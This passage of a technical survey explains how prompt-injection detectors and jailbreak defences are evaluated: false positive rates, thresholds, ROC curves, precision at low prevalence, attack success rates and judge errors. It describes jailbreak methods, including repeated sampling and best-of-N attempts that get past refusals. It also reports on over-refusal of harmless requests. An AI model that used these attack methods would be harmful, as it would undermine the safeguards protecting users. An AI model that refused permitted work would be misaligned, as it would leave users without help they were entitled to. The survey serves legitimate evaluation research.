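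Shire and Kim then tried to fix DeBERTa by adding 419 harmless lookalikes to its training data. None appeared in the test sets, but they were similar in style to the 600 written prompts. The FPR on the written prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%, so testing on the written prompts alone would have made the problem look solved.

Specialist text can trigger false positives even if it has nothing to do with security. A simple detector based on word frequencies flagged none of 250 harmless medical items, 0.4% of the code and 1.2% of the finance items, but 25.2% of the legal ones. It treated words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "directives" as strong signs of an attack, which might explain the high rate for legal text.

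A rate on any of these sets does not predict how many users a deployed guard will block, as Shire and Kim themselves stress. The 31.4% would apply only to an operator whose users wrote only prompts of this kind. Stress tests help identify which harmless requests a defence mishandles, but an operator needs its own traffic to learn how common those requests are.

### What counts as a block

So far a flag has meant a block, but many defences have a third option, which is to refer an item to a person. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited a defence of their own that does this. It checks text passing between a language model and outside tools, and allows, refers or denies each item. They ran it on 5,000 labelled items:

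| | Allowed | Referred | Denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 182 | 3,269 | 28 | 3,479 |
| Harmless | 1,343 | 155 | 23 | 1,521 |

An FPR needs only two outcomes, so someone has to decide where the referrals go:

| Counted as flagged | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals and denials | 3,297 / 3,479 = 94.77% | 178 / 1,521 = 11.70% |
| Denials only | 28 / 3,479 = 0.80% | 23 / 1,521 = 1.51% |

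Both rows describe the same run. A careless developer could take the detection rate from the top row and the FPR from the bottom one, and advertise a guard that catches 95% of attacks with 1.5% false positives. To prevent this, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the counts for every outcome, along with the share of items referred.

The defence referred 68.5% of all test items for review, which is more than any reviewing team could handle at scale. The share would be lower in real use, because about 70% of the test items were attacks. The defence referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless items, or about 10%. At that rate, an operator with a million mostly harmless messages a day would still have roughly 100,000 to review.

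In another run, a language model reviewed some of the referrals and could change them to denials. It did so for 1,492 items, of which 49 were harmless. If referrals count as flags, the detection rate and FPR stay the same, because those items were already flagged. If only denials count, the FPR rises from 1.51% to 4.73% and the detection rate from 0.80% to 42.28%. Counting referrals as flags therefore hides that the extra step denied more harmful items and also more harmless ones.

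The individual records showed that even the 1.51% came from running a check on the wrong text. All 23 wrongful denials came from a component meant to check the tools' replies for leaked passwords and keys. The test had no replies, so the software ran this component on the first 100 characters of each input instead. One of the denied items was a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

The 11.70% FPR also depended on the makeup of the harmless set. About half the items were copies of other items in the set, each placed inside a fixed template imitating a tool call. The defence flagged 3.21% of these copies, compared with 21.15% of the same texts without the template. A larger share of templated items would have lowered the FPR without any change to the defence.

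### Precision when harm is rare

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as harmful items become rarer. It follows from the detection rate d, the false positive rate f and the prevalence p, which is the share of all items that are harmful. Among N items:

- pN are harmful, and the guard flags d × pN of them.
- (1 − p)N are harmless, and the guard flags f × (1 − p)N of them.

Dividing the correct flags by all flags, and cancelling N, gives:

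Precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The guard in the opening section had a detection rate of 85% and an FPR of 0.5%. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, its precision is:

(0.85 × 0.001) / (0.85 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999) = 0.00085 / 0.005845 ≈ 14.5%

About six of every seven flags are false alarms. The next table keeps the detection rate at 85% and varies the other two quantities:

| FPR | 1 harmful item in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
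|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65.4% | 14.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 95.0% | 63.2% | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.05% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 63.0% | 14.5% |

When harmful items become ten times rarer, the FPR has to fall to about a tenth of its previous value to keep precision the same. The example guard would need an FPR of about 0.085% for half of its flags to be correct when 1 item in 1,000 is harmful.

Shire and Kim did the same calculation for two detectors that both had an F1 above 98% on the ordinary test set:

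| Harmless items per attack | Precision of DeBERTa | Precision of DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 99 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 999 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

When harmless items outnumber attacks 999 to 1, DeBERTa raises about 13 false alarms for every attack it catches. DistilBERT, a smaller language model, raises about 25, even though the two detectors' F1 scores differ by only half a point.

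These figures are for ordinary harmless text. DeBERTa's FPR was 31.4% on the security prompts from public collections. If every harmless message resembled those prompts and DeBERTa still caught nearly every attack, its precision at the same prevalence would be about 0.3%. The accuracy of a precision estimate therefore depends on how closely the harmless test items resemble the operator's traffic.

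How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. It is a serious problem if each flag goes to a reviewer or leads to a ban. In Anthropic's 2026 system, the probe flags 5.5% of traffic and only passes it to a second classifier. The whole system refuses 0.05%, so roughly one escalation in 110 ends in a refusal. The other 109 use some computation, but users never notice them.

### What a false positive costs the user

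An FPR also weights all false positives equally. Shire and Kim point out that a block by an input filter is final, since the request never reaches the model, while a user whom the model refuses can sometimes rephrase the request or explain its purpose. The output filter that Sharma and colleagues built scores an answer while the model is writing it, so it can cut off a harmless explanation halfway through.

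False positives also tend to fall on the same people. Someone who uses a product for recipes might never see a block. But if a chemist asked the same product ten questions like those in GPQA, and each had an independent 26% chance of being blocked by the first Constitutional Classifiers, the chance of at least one block would be about 95%.

A defence can also make answers worse without blocking anything. Safety training or a safety prompt may lead a model to leave out useful details, or to answer part of a question and decline the rest. *XSTest* counted partial refusals separately and found that the Llama 2 version that fully refused 38% of the safe prompts partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

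A tester has to give the same harmless tasks to the model with and without the defence to detect a loss of quality. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite another group's test of this kind, on a defence that combined digital signatures, checks by a language model and simple rules. With the full combination, the FPR was 21.6%, and the share of tasks completed successfully fell from 93.5% to 78.4%. The drop in completed tasks is probably more useful than the FPR for choosing a defence, because it includes harm to answers that no filter blocked.

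## Thresholds: comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

An operator whose guard blocks too many harmless requests can usually make it more lenient, but the guard will then miss more harm. One guard can therefore produce many pairs of detection rate and false positive rate, and its developers choose which pair to publish.

### From scores to a curve

A guard flags an item if its score reaches the threshold. If the guard answers with a word such as "unsafe", the score is the probability it gave that word. Suppose a guard gives these scores to five harmful and ten harmless items:

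- Harmful: 0.97, 0.91, 0.78, 0.62, 0.35
- Harmless: 0.85, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02

Each threshold gives a different result:

| Threshold | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 / 5 = 40% | 0 / 10 = 0% |
| 0.60 | 4 / 5 = 80% | 1 / 10 = 10% |
| 0.50 | 4 / 5 = 80% | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| 0.33 | 5 / 5 = 100% | 3 / 10 = 30% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a guard's detection rate (vertical axis) against its false positive rate, or FPR (horizontal axis), at every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the guard flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The curve for a guard that scored items at random would follow the diagonal, and the curve for a perfect guard would go straight up the left edge. A published detection rate and FPR give only one point on the curve, and the rest could have almost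 any shape.

The detection rate at a fixed FPR is the highest detection rate that any threshold gives without exceeding that FPR. For this guard, it is 80% at an FPR of 10% and 40% at an FPR of 0%.

Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, the harmful item scores higher in 45 of the 50 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.90. The AUC averages the detection rate over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, most of which no operator would accept. FPRs below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. A guard that caught nothing at FPRs below 1% and everything at FPRs of 1% or more would have an AUC of 0.99.

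Real detectors can also look much better on AUC than at a low FPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) trained several prompt injection detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on other collections. One collection pairs 339 attacks with the 339 harmless lookalikes in NotInject. On this collection, a simple detector based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.92 but caught only 23% of the attacks at an FPR of 1%.

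The threshold with the best F1 can also be too lenient, because F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test. Goehausen and Sousa give results at two thresholds for Gate, their company's detector. The threshold with the highest F1, 98.7%, has an FPR of 4.2% and a detection rate of 98.9%. A stricter one has an F1 of 97.4%, an FPR of 1.0% and a detection rate of 95.4%. F1 is higher at the lenient threshold because most of the test items are attacks. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would get about four times as many false alarms at that threshold, and the detection rate would be 3.5 percentage points higher.

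Choosing between detectors by F1 causes the same problem. Akinrele and Gowda report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones. On two of their test sets, the detector with the highest macro-F1 caught fewer attacks at a 1% FPR than another detector did:

| Test set | Detector | Macro-F1 | Detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and harmless lookalikes | Word frequencies | 80.8% | 23.2% |
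| | DeBERTa | 73.1% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary injection benchmark | Sentence meaning plus rules | 73.0% | 6.3% |
| | RoBERTa (a small language model) plus rules | 63.7% | 11.8% |

These figures are averages over three versions of each detector, trained on different splits of the data. DeBERTa averaged 35.2%, but its results varied a lot between versions, so its lead at a 1% false positive rate is uncertain.

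### An invented reversal

Suppose the developers of guard A report 90% detection at an FPR of 2%, and those of guard B report 80% at 0.2%, on the same items and with the same rule for what counts as a flag. A appears to be ahead by ten points. On a million messages of which 1,000 are harmful, A would catch 900 and raise about 20,000 false alarms, while B would catch 800 and raise about 2,000. If the operator's reviewers can handle only 2,000 false alarms, A needs a stricter threshold, and its detection rate drops:

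| | Detection at 0.2% FPR | Detection at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 65% | 90% (published) |
| Guard B | 80% (published) | 88% |

B is ahead by 15 percentage points at the lower FPR, but A is ahead by two at the higher FPR of 2%. Their ROC curves cross between these rates, so neither guard is better for every operator.

Two published points are sometimes enough to compare guards without the full curves. If B has a higher detection rate and a lower FPR than A, B is ahead at both published FPRs, because loosening B's threshold to match A's FPR cannot lower B's detection rate, and tightening A's threshold to match B's FPR cannot raise A's. If one guard has both the higher detection rate and the higher FPR, as A does here, the two points are not enough to tell which is better at the same FPR.

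### GuardrailAgent and Llama Guard 4

A comparison from November 2026 has this problem. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, describe a defence that compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks. A language model then checks the remaining prompts against summaries of published attack methods, and a last step compares the protected model's answer with known jailbroken answers. They tested GuardrailAgent and several rivals, all at default settings, on 1,440 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, most of them simple requests written by ChatGPT. These are the results with ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, as the target:

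| Defence | Detection rate | FPR | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.9% | 1.6% | 95.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 0.1% | 83.5% |
| PromptGuard (prompts only) | 53.5% | 0.6% | 71.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.6% | 2.2% | 61.3% |

Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless prompts, weighted by how many of each the test contains.

GuardrailAgent clearly beats OpenAI Moderation on this test, with a higher detection rate and a lower false positive rate. Its lead over Llama Guard 4 is harder to interpret because GuardrailAgent caught about 315 more attacks but flagged 16 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged only one.

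The higher F1 does show that GuardrailAgent made fewer errors on this mixture of prompts, about 104 compared with 404. But 59% of the prompts were attacks. If both defences kept the same detection rates and FPRs on 100,000 messages of which 1% were harmful, their errors would look like this:

| Defence | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | F1 for harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 61 | 1,584 | 53% |
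| Llama Guard 4 | 280 | 99 | 79% |

Llama Guard 4 has the higher F1 when fewer than roughly 5% of messages are harmful, and GuardrailAgent does above that share. Even below it, an operator who cares far more about misses than false alarms might prefer GuardrailAgent.

F1 also does not show which defence separates attacks from harmless prompts better. To find out, a tester would have to make GuardrailAgent flag fewer prompts until its FPR fell to 0.1%, or make Llama Guard 4 flag more until its FPR rose to 1.6%. Some of GuardrailAgent's 22-point lead may well survive, but lowering the FPR can reduce detection by more than that. On the set with harmless lookalikes, Akinrele and Gowda's word-frequency detector fell from 54% detection at an FPR of 5% to 23% at 1%. The test would also need many more harmless prompts, because 0.1% of 1,000 is one prompt. And since GuardrailAgent combines several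 similarity scores with a language model's verdict, the tester would have to decide which of its settings to adjust.

### Matching against published figures

Goehausen and Sousa try to solve this problem for Gate without running any rival themselves. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They collect rivals' published scores on 16 public benchmarks.
2. If a source gives a rival's FPR on a benchmark, they find the threshold at which Gate has the same FPR on that benchmark.
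3. They recalculate Gate's score at that threshold, usually its F1, and compare it with the rival's published score.
4. They resample the benchmark's items 10,000 times to get a range for Gate's score, and do not claim a win if the rival's score falls inside it.

Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate (FPR) can change which one scores higher. On ILION-Bench, a set of 400 items, Gate's F1 at its usual threshold is 74.6%, compared with 80.9% for Lakera Guard, a commercial detector. Lakera's published FPR on this benchmark is 29.5%, and when Goehausen and Sousa loosen Gate's threshold to match, its F1 rises to 83.9%. Gate had scored lower because its usual threshold is much stricter. However, few operators would accept an FPR of 29.5%, so the new ranking has limited practical use.

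Goehausen and Sousa admit that the procedure slightly overstates Gate's performance, because they pick each matched threshold on the same items they then use to score it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmless items and the target FPR is 1%. The most lenient threshold that meets the target lies just above the second-highest harmless score. On average, 2 in 101 new harmless items of the same kind, or about 2%, would score above that threshold. The guard's real FPR would be about twice the target, but the table would report its detection rate as if the FPR were 1%. With 1,000 harmless items, the real FPR would average 11 in 1,001, or about 1.1%, so the problem mainly affects small benchmarks.

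BIPIA, one of Gate's benchmarks, has 125 items. Gate's F1 on it is 80.2% at its usual threshold, compared with a published 88.0% for the best rival. With a threshold that matches the rival's false positive rate of 0.0%, Gate's F1 is 91.9%. That threshold only has to lie above the scores of the harmless items in this small set, and new harmless items could easily score higher.

Goehausen and Sousa's rule for reporting the matches is a larger concern, because it can only make Gate, their own company's product, look better. In the column that compares Gate with its best rival on each benchmark, they add a matched figure only if matching raises Gate's score. If matching with the best rival wouldn't raise it, they move down the ranking until they find a rival for which it would. On the Deepset benchmark, the best rival has a published F1 of 88.0%, but they match Gate with Vigil, which has 61.5%,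 and report a lead of 30 points.

Goehausen and Sousa's separate comparison with Lakera covers seven benchmarks, but it matches the two products' FPRs on only two. Gate leads by 6.4 points on one and by 3.0 points on the other, ILION-Bench. Two more benchmarks contain only harmless items, so there is nothing to match. For the remaining three, they had no FPR for Lakera and set Gate's to 1% instead. Gate's largest lead over Lakera, again about 30 points, is on one of these three, and the published figures don't show whether the two products had similar FPRs there.

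A fairer test would run every guard on the same items. The tester would set each guard's threshold to give the same FPR on one set of harmless items, then measure detection and FPR on separate items. The measured FPRs would differ slightly, so the tester should publish them too.

### When a threshold stops working

A threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on one model or dataset may give a very different rate on another. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on older versions of open models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran the same probes and thresholds on the newer versions. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by more than half in one case.

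The largest rise came when they moved a probe from the basic version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions:

| | Before the update | After, same threshold | After, threshold set again |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 1.0% | 15.1% | About 1% |
| Detection rate | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| AUC | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.911 |

At a matched FPR, the probe had become slightly worse, even though its detection rate had doubled at the unchanged threshold. The AUC did not reflect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. An update that adds the same amount to every score preserves that order but can move many harmless prompts past the threshold.

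The one large fall in detection rate, from 73.8% to 36.5%, came after an update to a different Mistral model, again with almost no change in AUC. An operator who checked only the AUC would not have noticed that the probe was missing far more harm.

Shire and Kim corrected the FPR by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold from the new scores. This needed no new labels and brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine cases in the first part of the study. The study covers only models with up to 9 billion parameters. The change behind the largest rise in FPR was also bigger than a routine update, because the newer model had been through instruction training and received its prompts without their usual chat formatting.

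Retraining the same detector can change its threshold. In their PIDS-Bench study, Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times with different random starting points, and the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A tester who rebuilds a detector from another paper therefore can't just copy the threshold from that paper.

Resetting the threshold helps only if harmful items still tend to score higher than harmless ones. Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard's injection scanner, which they had not trained. On the ordinary injection benchmark, it caught 33% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, more than any detector they had trained. On the set with harmless lookalikes, it caught no attacks at an FPR of 1% and one of 339 (0.3%) at an FPR of 5%, which allowed up to 16 false alarms.

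Those rates come from the scanner's ROC curve on that same test set, so they already use the best threshold for that data. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that detectors fail at low FPRs largely because they are poorly calibrated: their scores do not match real probabilities. Poor calibration can explain why a threshold chosen on one dataset works badly on another, but not the scanner's 0%, because recalibrating the scores would normally leave their order, and therefore the ROC curve, unchanged. The scanner's scores had largely stopped separating these attacks from the lookalikes.

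In a milder case from PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that would give an F1 of at least 95% on ordinary test data and an FPR of at most 10% on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. None of the detectors they trained met both targets at any threshold. At its most favourable threshold, DeBERTa still flagged about 23% of the harmless prompts on average.

### Refusing more, or separating better

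Safety training and safety prompts usually have no threshold to adjust, but they can have the same effect as loosening one. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang et al., EMNLP 2025) distinguishes two ways a defence can make a model refuse more harmful requests. A "safety shift" makes the model more likely to refuse any request, while "harmfulness discrimination" increases the difference between how the model treats harmful and harmless requests.

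The researchers asked a model whether it would refuse or comply with each harmful or harmless request, and recorded the probability it gave to refusing. They then measured how far a defence moved the average probability for each group, and how far it moved the two groups' distributions apart. Suppose the average probability of refusal is 40% for harmful requests and 10% for harmless ones. A defence that raises both by 20 points, to 60% and 30%, produces a safety shift, since the gap stays at 30 points. One that changes them to 55% and 5% widens the gap to 50 points.

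Long and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images as well as text. Safety reminders in the prompt and further safety training mostly shifted refusals upwards for both groups. Rewriting the request, or having the model analyse its intention first, mostly improved discrimination. In a separate test, they counted actual answers on MOSSBench, whose harmless requests can look harmful. The smaller LLaVA model gave these results:

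| Defence | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 3% |
| Example exchanges in the prompt | 37% | 5% |
| Safety training | 50% | 12% |
| Analysing the intention first | 20% | 1% |

Analysing the intention improved both figures, so the model separated harmful from harmless requests better, but it still let through four out of five harmful ones. The improvement did not carry over to the larger LLaVA model, which mostly became more willing to answer. The share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 30% to 26%, and the share of harmless requests it left unanswered fell from 4% to 3%.

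Safety training stopped the largest share of harmful requests but also left the largest share of harmless ones unanswered, so these figures alone don't show whether it made the model better at distinguishing the two. A tester could find out by taking the model without safety training, using its probability of refusal as a score, and lowering the threshold for refusal until it left 12% of harmless requests unanswered. If it then stopped about 50% of the harmful ones, safety training would have done no more than a lower threshold could. The same check is easier for a new guard model, because the tester only has to adjust the old guard's threshold until both flag the same share of harmless items.

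## How attack success is counted and judged

Researchers use the name attack success rate (ASR) for several different calculations, and a judge's mistakes can distort all of them.

### Several success rates from one test

Suppose a tester tries five attacks on Lockgate, once each, for ten harmful goals. The judge finds six harmful answers among the 50:

| Goal | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 |
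|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | – | – |
| 2 | – | Harmful | – | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | – | Harmful | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | Harmful |
| 5 to 10 | – | – | – | – | – |

Luo and Han list three formulas that papers use for the ASR. In these, D is the number of goals, N the number of attempts at each goal, and V the number of attack variants:

- Averaged over attempts: successful attempts / (D × N)
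- Best of N attempts: goals with at least one success in N attempts / D
- Best of V variants: goals on which at least one of V variants succeeds / D

Lockgate's average ASR is 6 / 50 = 12%, and its best-of-five-variants ASR is 4 / 10 = 40%. If the five columns were five repetitions of one attack, the 40% would be a best-of-five-attempts ASR.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe another version, the ASR of the single most successful variant. In this example, that is attack 2, with 2 / 10 = 20%. They found papers using the name "Top-1" both for this figure and for the one that gives 40%, so readers can't tell from the name alone which formula was used. They also distinguish attacks tuned on the test goals from attacks tuned on other goals. Tuning on the test goals tends to give a higher ASR, for the same reason that choosing a threshold on the test items makes a guard look better than it is.

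### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that are sensible to compare. To check this, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals the test represents, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately estimates its quantity. This requires goals that are actually harmful (see the section on coverage) and a judge that correctly applies the stated definition of success.

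Unequal numbers of attempts break the first condition. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 98.1% |

If one success in 392 attempts is enough, a goal on which an attack fails 99 times out of 100 has about a 98% chance of being counted as a success (1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98).

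The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on a version of Llama 2. The developers of the newer attack reported an ASR of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for an established attack, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the description of the tests that the newer attack had produced 392 answers per goal, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the older attack had produced only one. The newer attack may still be more effective, but these two results don't establish that.

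They then repeated part of the experiment with 100 prompts. The newer attack relied on varying the settings that control how a model picks its words, so they drew 49 answers to each prompt under each of 49 settings. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 ASR rose as the settings made the answers more random. Most of the attack's apparent advantage seems to have come from the extra attempts, which helped most when the answers varied.

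Because of the same effect, two defences with the same average ASR can differ under repeated attempts. Suppose attacks on defence A always succeed for 20 of 100 goals and never for the other 80, while attacks on defence B succeed on 20% of attempts for every goal. Both defences have an average ASR of 20%, but the best-of-ten ASR is still 20% for A and about 89% for B. Reporting the ASR after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would reveal this difference.

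### Plain requests, repeated

Repeating a request can be an effective attack even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the small Llama 2 chat model 160 plain requests from an earlier study, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an ASR of 88% on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable.

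The 83% is a baseline for attacks. A complicated attack with 50 attempts per goal has to beat 50 plain requests, so anyone testing a new defence should also include repeated plain requests among the attacks. The figure does not mean that Llama 2 will eventually comply with most dangerous requests, because many of the 160 prompts were harmless, as the same researchers showed. When Luo and Han sent 100 plain harmful requests from another benchmark to a Llama 2 model, up to 80 times each, it gave a harmful answer to only 9. They also used a less random setting and another judge, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

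Luo and Han deal with unequal attempts by fixing a query budget, a maximum number of requests per goal. A goal counts as a success if any variant or repetition succeeds within the budget:

ASR within a budget = goals with at least one success within the budget / D

With a budget of 36 attempts, an attack with 4 variants gets 9 repetitions of each, and an attack with 36 variants gets one. This is fair among attacks that share a budget, but budgets ranged from 5 to 80 across groups, and the budget alone can change the result a great deal. Raising it from 5 to 80 increased the number of plain requests that succeeded from 58 to 98 on Vicuna, but only from 5 to 9 on Claude Sonnet 4.

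Equal query counts don't guarantee equal effort either. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that some attacks use a lot of computation to prepare one prompt, while others send many prompts that each take little. Sending thousands of similar requests also makes an attacker easier to notice. The paper recommends fixing either the budget or the ASR and comparing the other. The realistic budget depends on the operator. An operator who suspends accounts after a few flagged requests has little use for an ASR measured over 10,000 attempts, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

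### How a judge's errors change the result

Even with equal budgets, the measured ASR depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose each goal gets one attempt, and let a be the true ASR. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. This FPR is separate from the rate at which a guard blocks harmless requests.

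Real successes make up a share a of all attempts, and the judge counts TPR × a of them. Failed attempts make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − a) of those. Adding the two gives:

Expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) provides real values for two judges, which its researchers compared with the majority vote of three experts on 100 answers. One judge was GPT-4 with a scoring prompt, and the other looked for keywords. Both missed 13.2% of the harmful answers, so both had a TPR of 86.8%. GPT-4's FPR was 4.8%, however, and the keyword judge's was 53.2%. Putting these rates into the formula gives:

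| True ASR | Expected ASR with the GPT-4 judge | Expected ASR with the keyword judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 53% |
| 5% | 9% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 67% |

If a judge's error rates are the same for two systems, the expected difference in their measured ASRs is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). TPR − FPR is 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for the keyword judge. If a defence cut the true ASR from 40% to 5%, the 35-point fall would therefore measure only about 12 points with the keyword judge.

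False positives matter most for strong defences, because nearly all the attacks on them fail. A defence that stopped every attack would still have a measured ASR of about 5% with the GPT-4 judge. In the rewritten abstract, attacks were judged successful on 3 of 100 goals against Lockgate and 6 against its rival. A judge of this quality could have produced both counts even if neither guard had let anything through.

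These errors also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed answers as harmful, independently each time, the earlier table for repeated attempts applies to its mistakes too. After 392 attempts, 98% of goals would count as successes even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Real judges tend to repeat the same mistakes on similar answers, so the increase will usually be slower. Beyer and colleagues still recommend checking flagged answers by hand, especially in tests that allow many attempts.

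As long as the judge's error rates are the same for both defences, the better defence should still come out ahead on average. The more serious problem arises when they differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures and the 80% accuracy are enough to work out the judge's error rates:

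| | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge labels its answers harmful more readily. Reporting that the judge is "80% accurate on both systems" would not reveal this problem.

### Judges compared with people

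Published accuracy figures for judges vary widely, partly because researchers test them on different answers. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the best judge, JADES, agreed with human labels on 92.3% of one dataset and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. The judge from the HarmBench benchmark agreed on 88.3% of the same data. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), the HarmBench judge had a false positive rate of 26.8%, largely because of errors on 100 harmless examples from XSTest.

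A judge's FPR may differ greatly from one dataset to another. Luo and Han used the HarmBench judge, and for one attack on Claude Sonnet 4 the judge flagged none of the 3,600 answers (36 attempts at each of 100 goals). If its FPR on those answers had been near 26.8%, it would have flagged hundreds of them. Most were probably plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looks at harder cases. Its researchers attacked four open models and used one judge, StrongREJECT, to select the answers that seemed harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these. They counted an answer as harmful if it at least partly complied with the request, even if its instructions would not have worked. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently because it swapped the two percentages.)

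The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the HarmBench judge scored as low as 45% on one combination of attack and model. Neither changing the threshold nor combining judges helped much. On some goals, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

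The result is less damning than the title suggests, because every answer in the test was either harmful or one that StrongREJECT had wrongly scored as harmful. A judge that correctly labelled 9,500 obvious refusals but only half of 500 such difficult answers would have an overall accuracy of 97.5%. The high accuracy in other studies and the near-random results here can therefore both be correct. The difficult answers matter most for an ASR, though, because they are the ones a judge may count as successes.

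To correct for failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, the researchers multiply the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of judged successes that people confirm. In one comparison of attacks, the attack with the highest uncorrected ASR had the lowest corrected ASR. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal, which gives the judge many chances to err. The correction does not account for real successes that the judge missed. The study did not test defences.

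Judge errors can also create a difference between two commercial models. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts:

| Who judged | o1 resisted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | About 0.004 |
| People | 92% | 90% | About 0.38 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally safe. With the automated judge, o1 seemed clearly safer, but the human labels gave no good evidence of a difference. The judge underestimated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by 4.5. Beyer and colleagues read the automated results off a chart, so these figures are approximate.

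### When a defence changes how often the judge is wrong

A defence can change the style of a model's answers to one the judge may not have seen in training, which can lead to judging errors. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 goals, used GPT-4o as the judge, and had people review every answer it flagged. The judge's "false positive rate" ranged from 1% for some models to 43% for one with circuit breaking, a form of safety training intended to make a model's output incoherent when it starts to produce something harmful. A judge may therefore be given a harmful beginning followed by nonsense.

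Hughes and colleagues don't state what the 43% is a percentage of. A false positive rate is normally a share of true failures, but their results for GPT-4o rule out that reading. The attack succeeded on 141 of the 159 goals, leaving 18 true failures, so even one false positive would give a rate of 5.6%, not the reported 1%. The 1% fits a share of judged successes, since one mistake among 142 judged successes is 0.7%. This reading also matches the procedure, in which people checked the flagged answers.

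If a share e of judged successes is false, then:

Corrected ASR = judged ASR × (1 − e)

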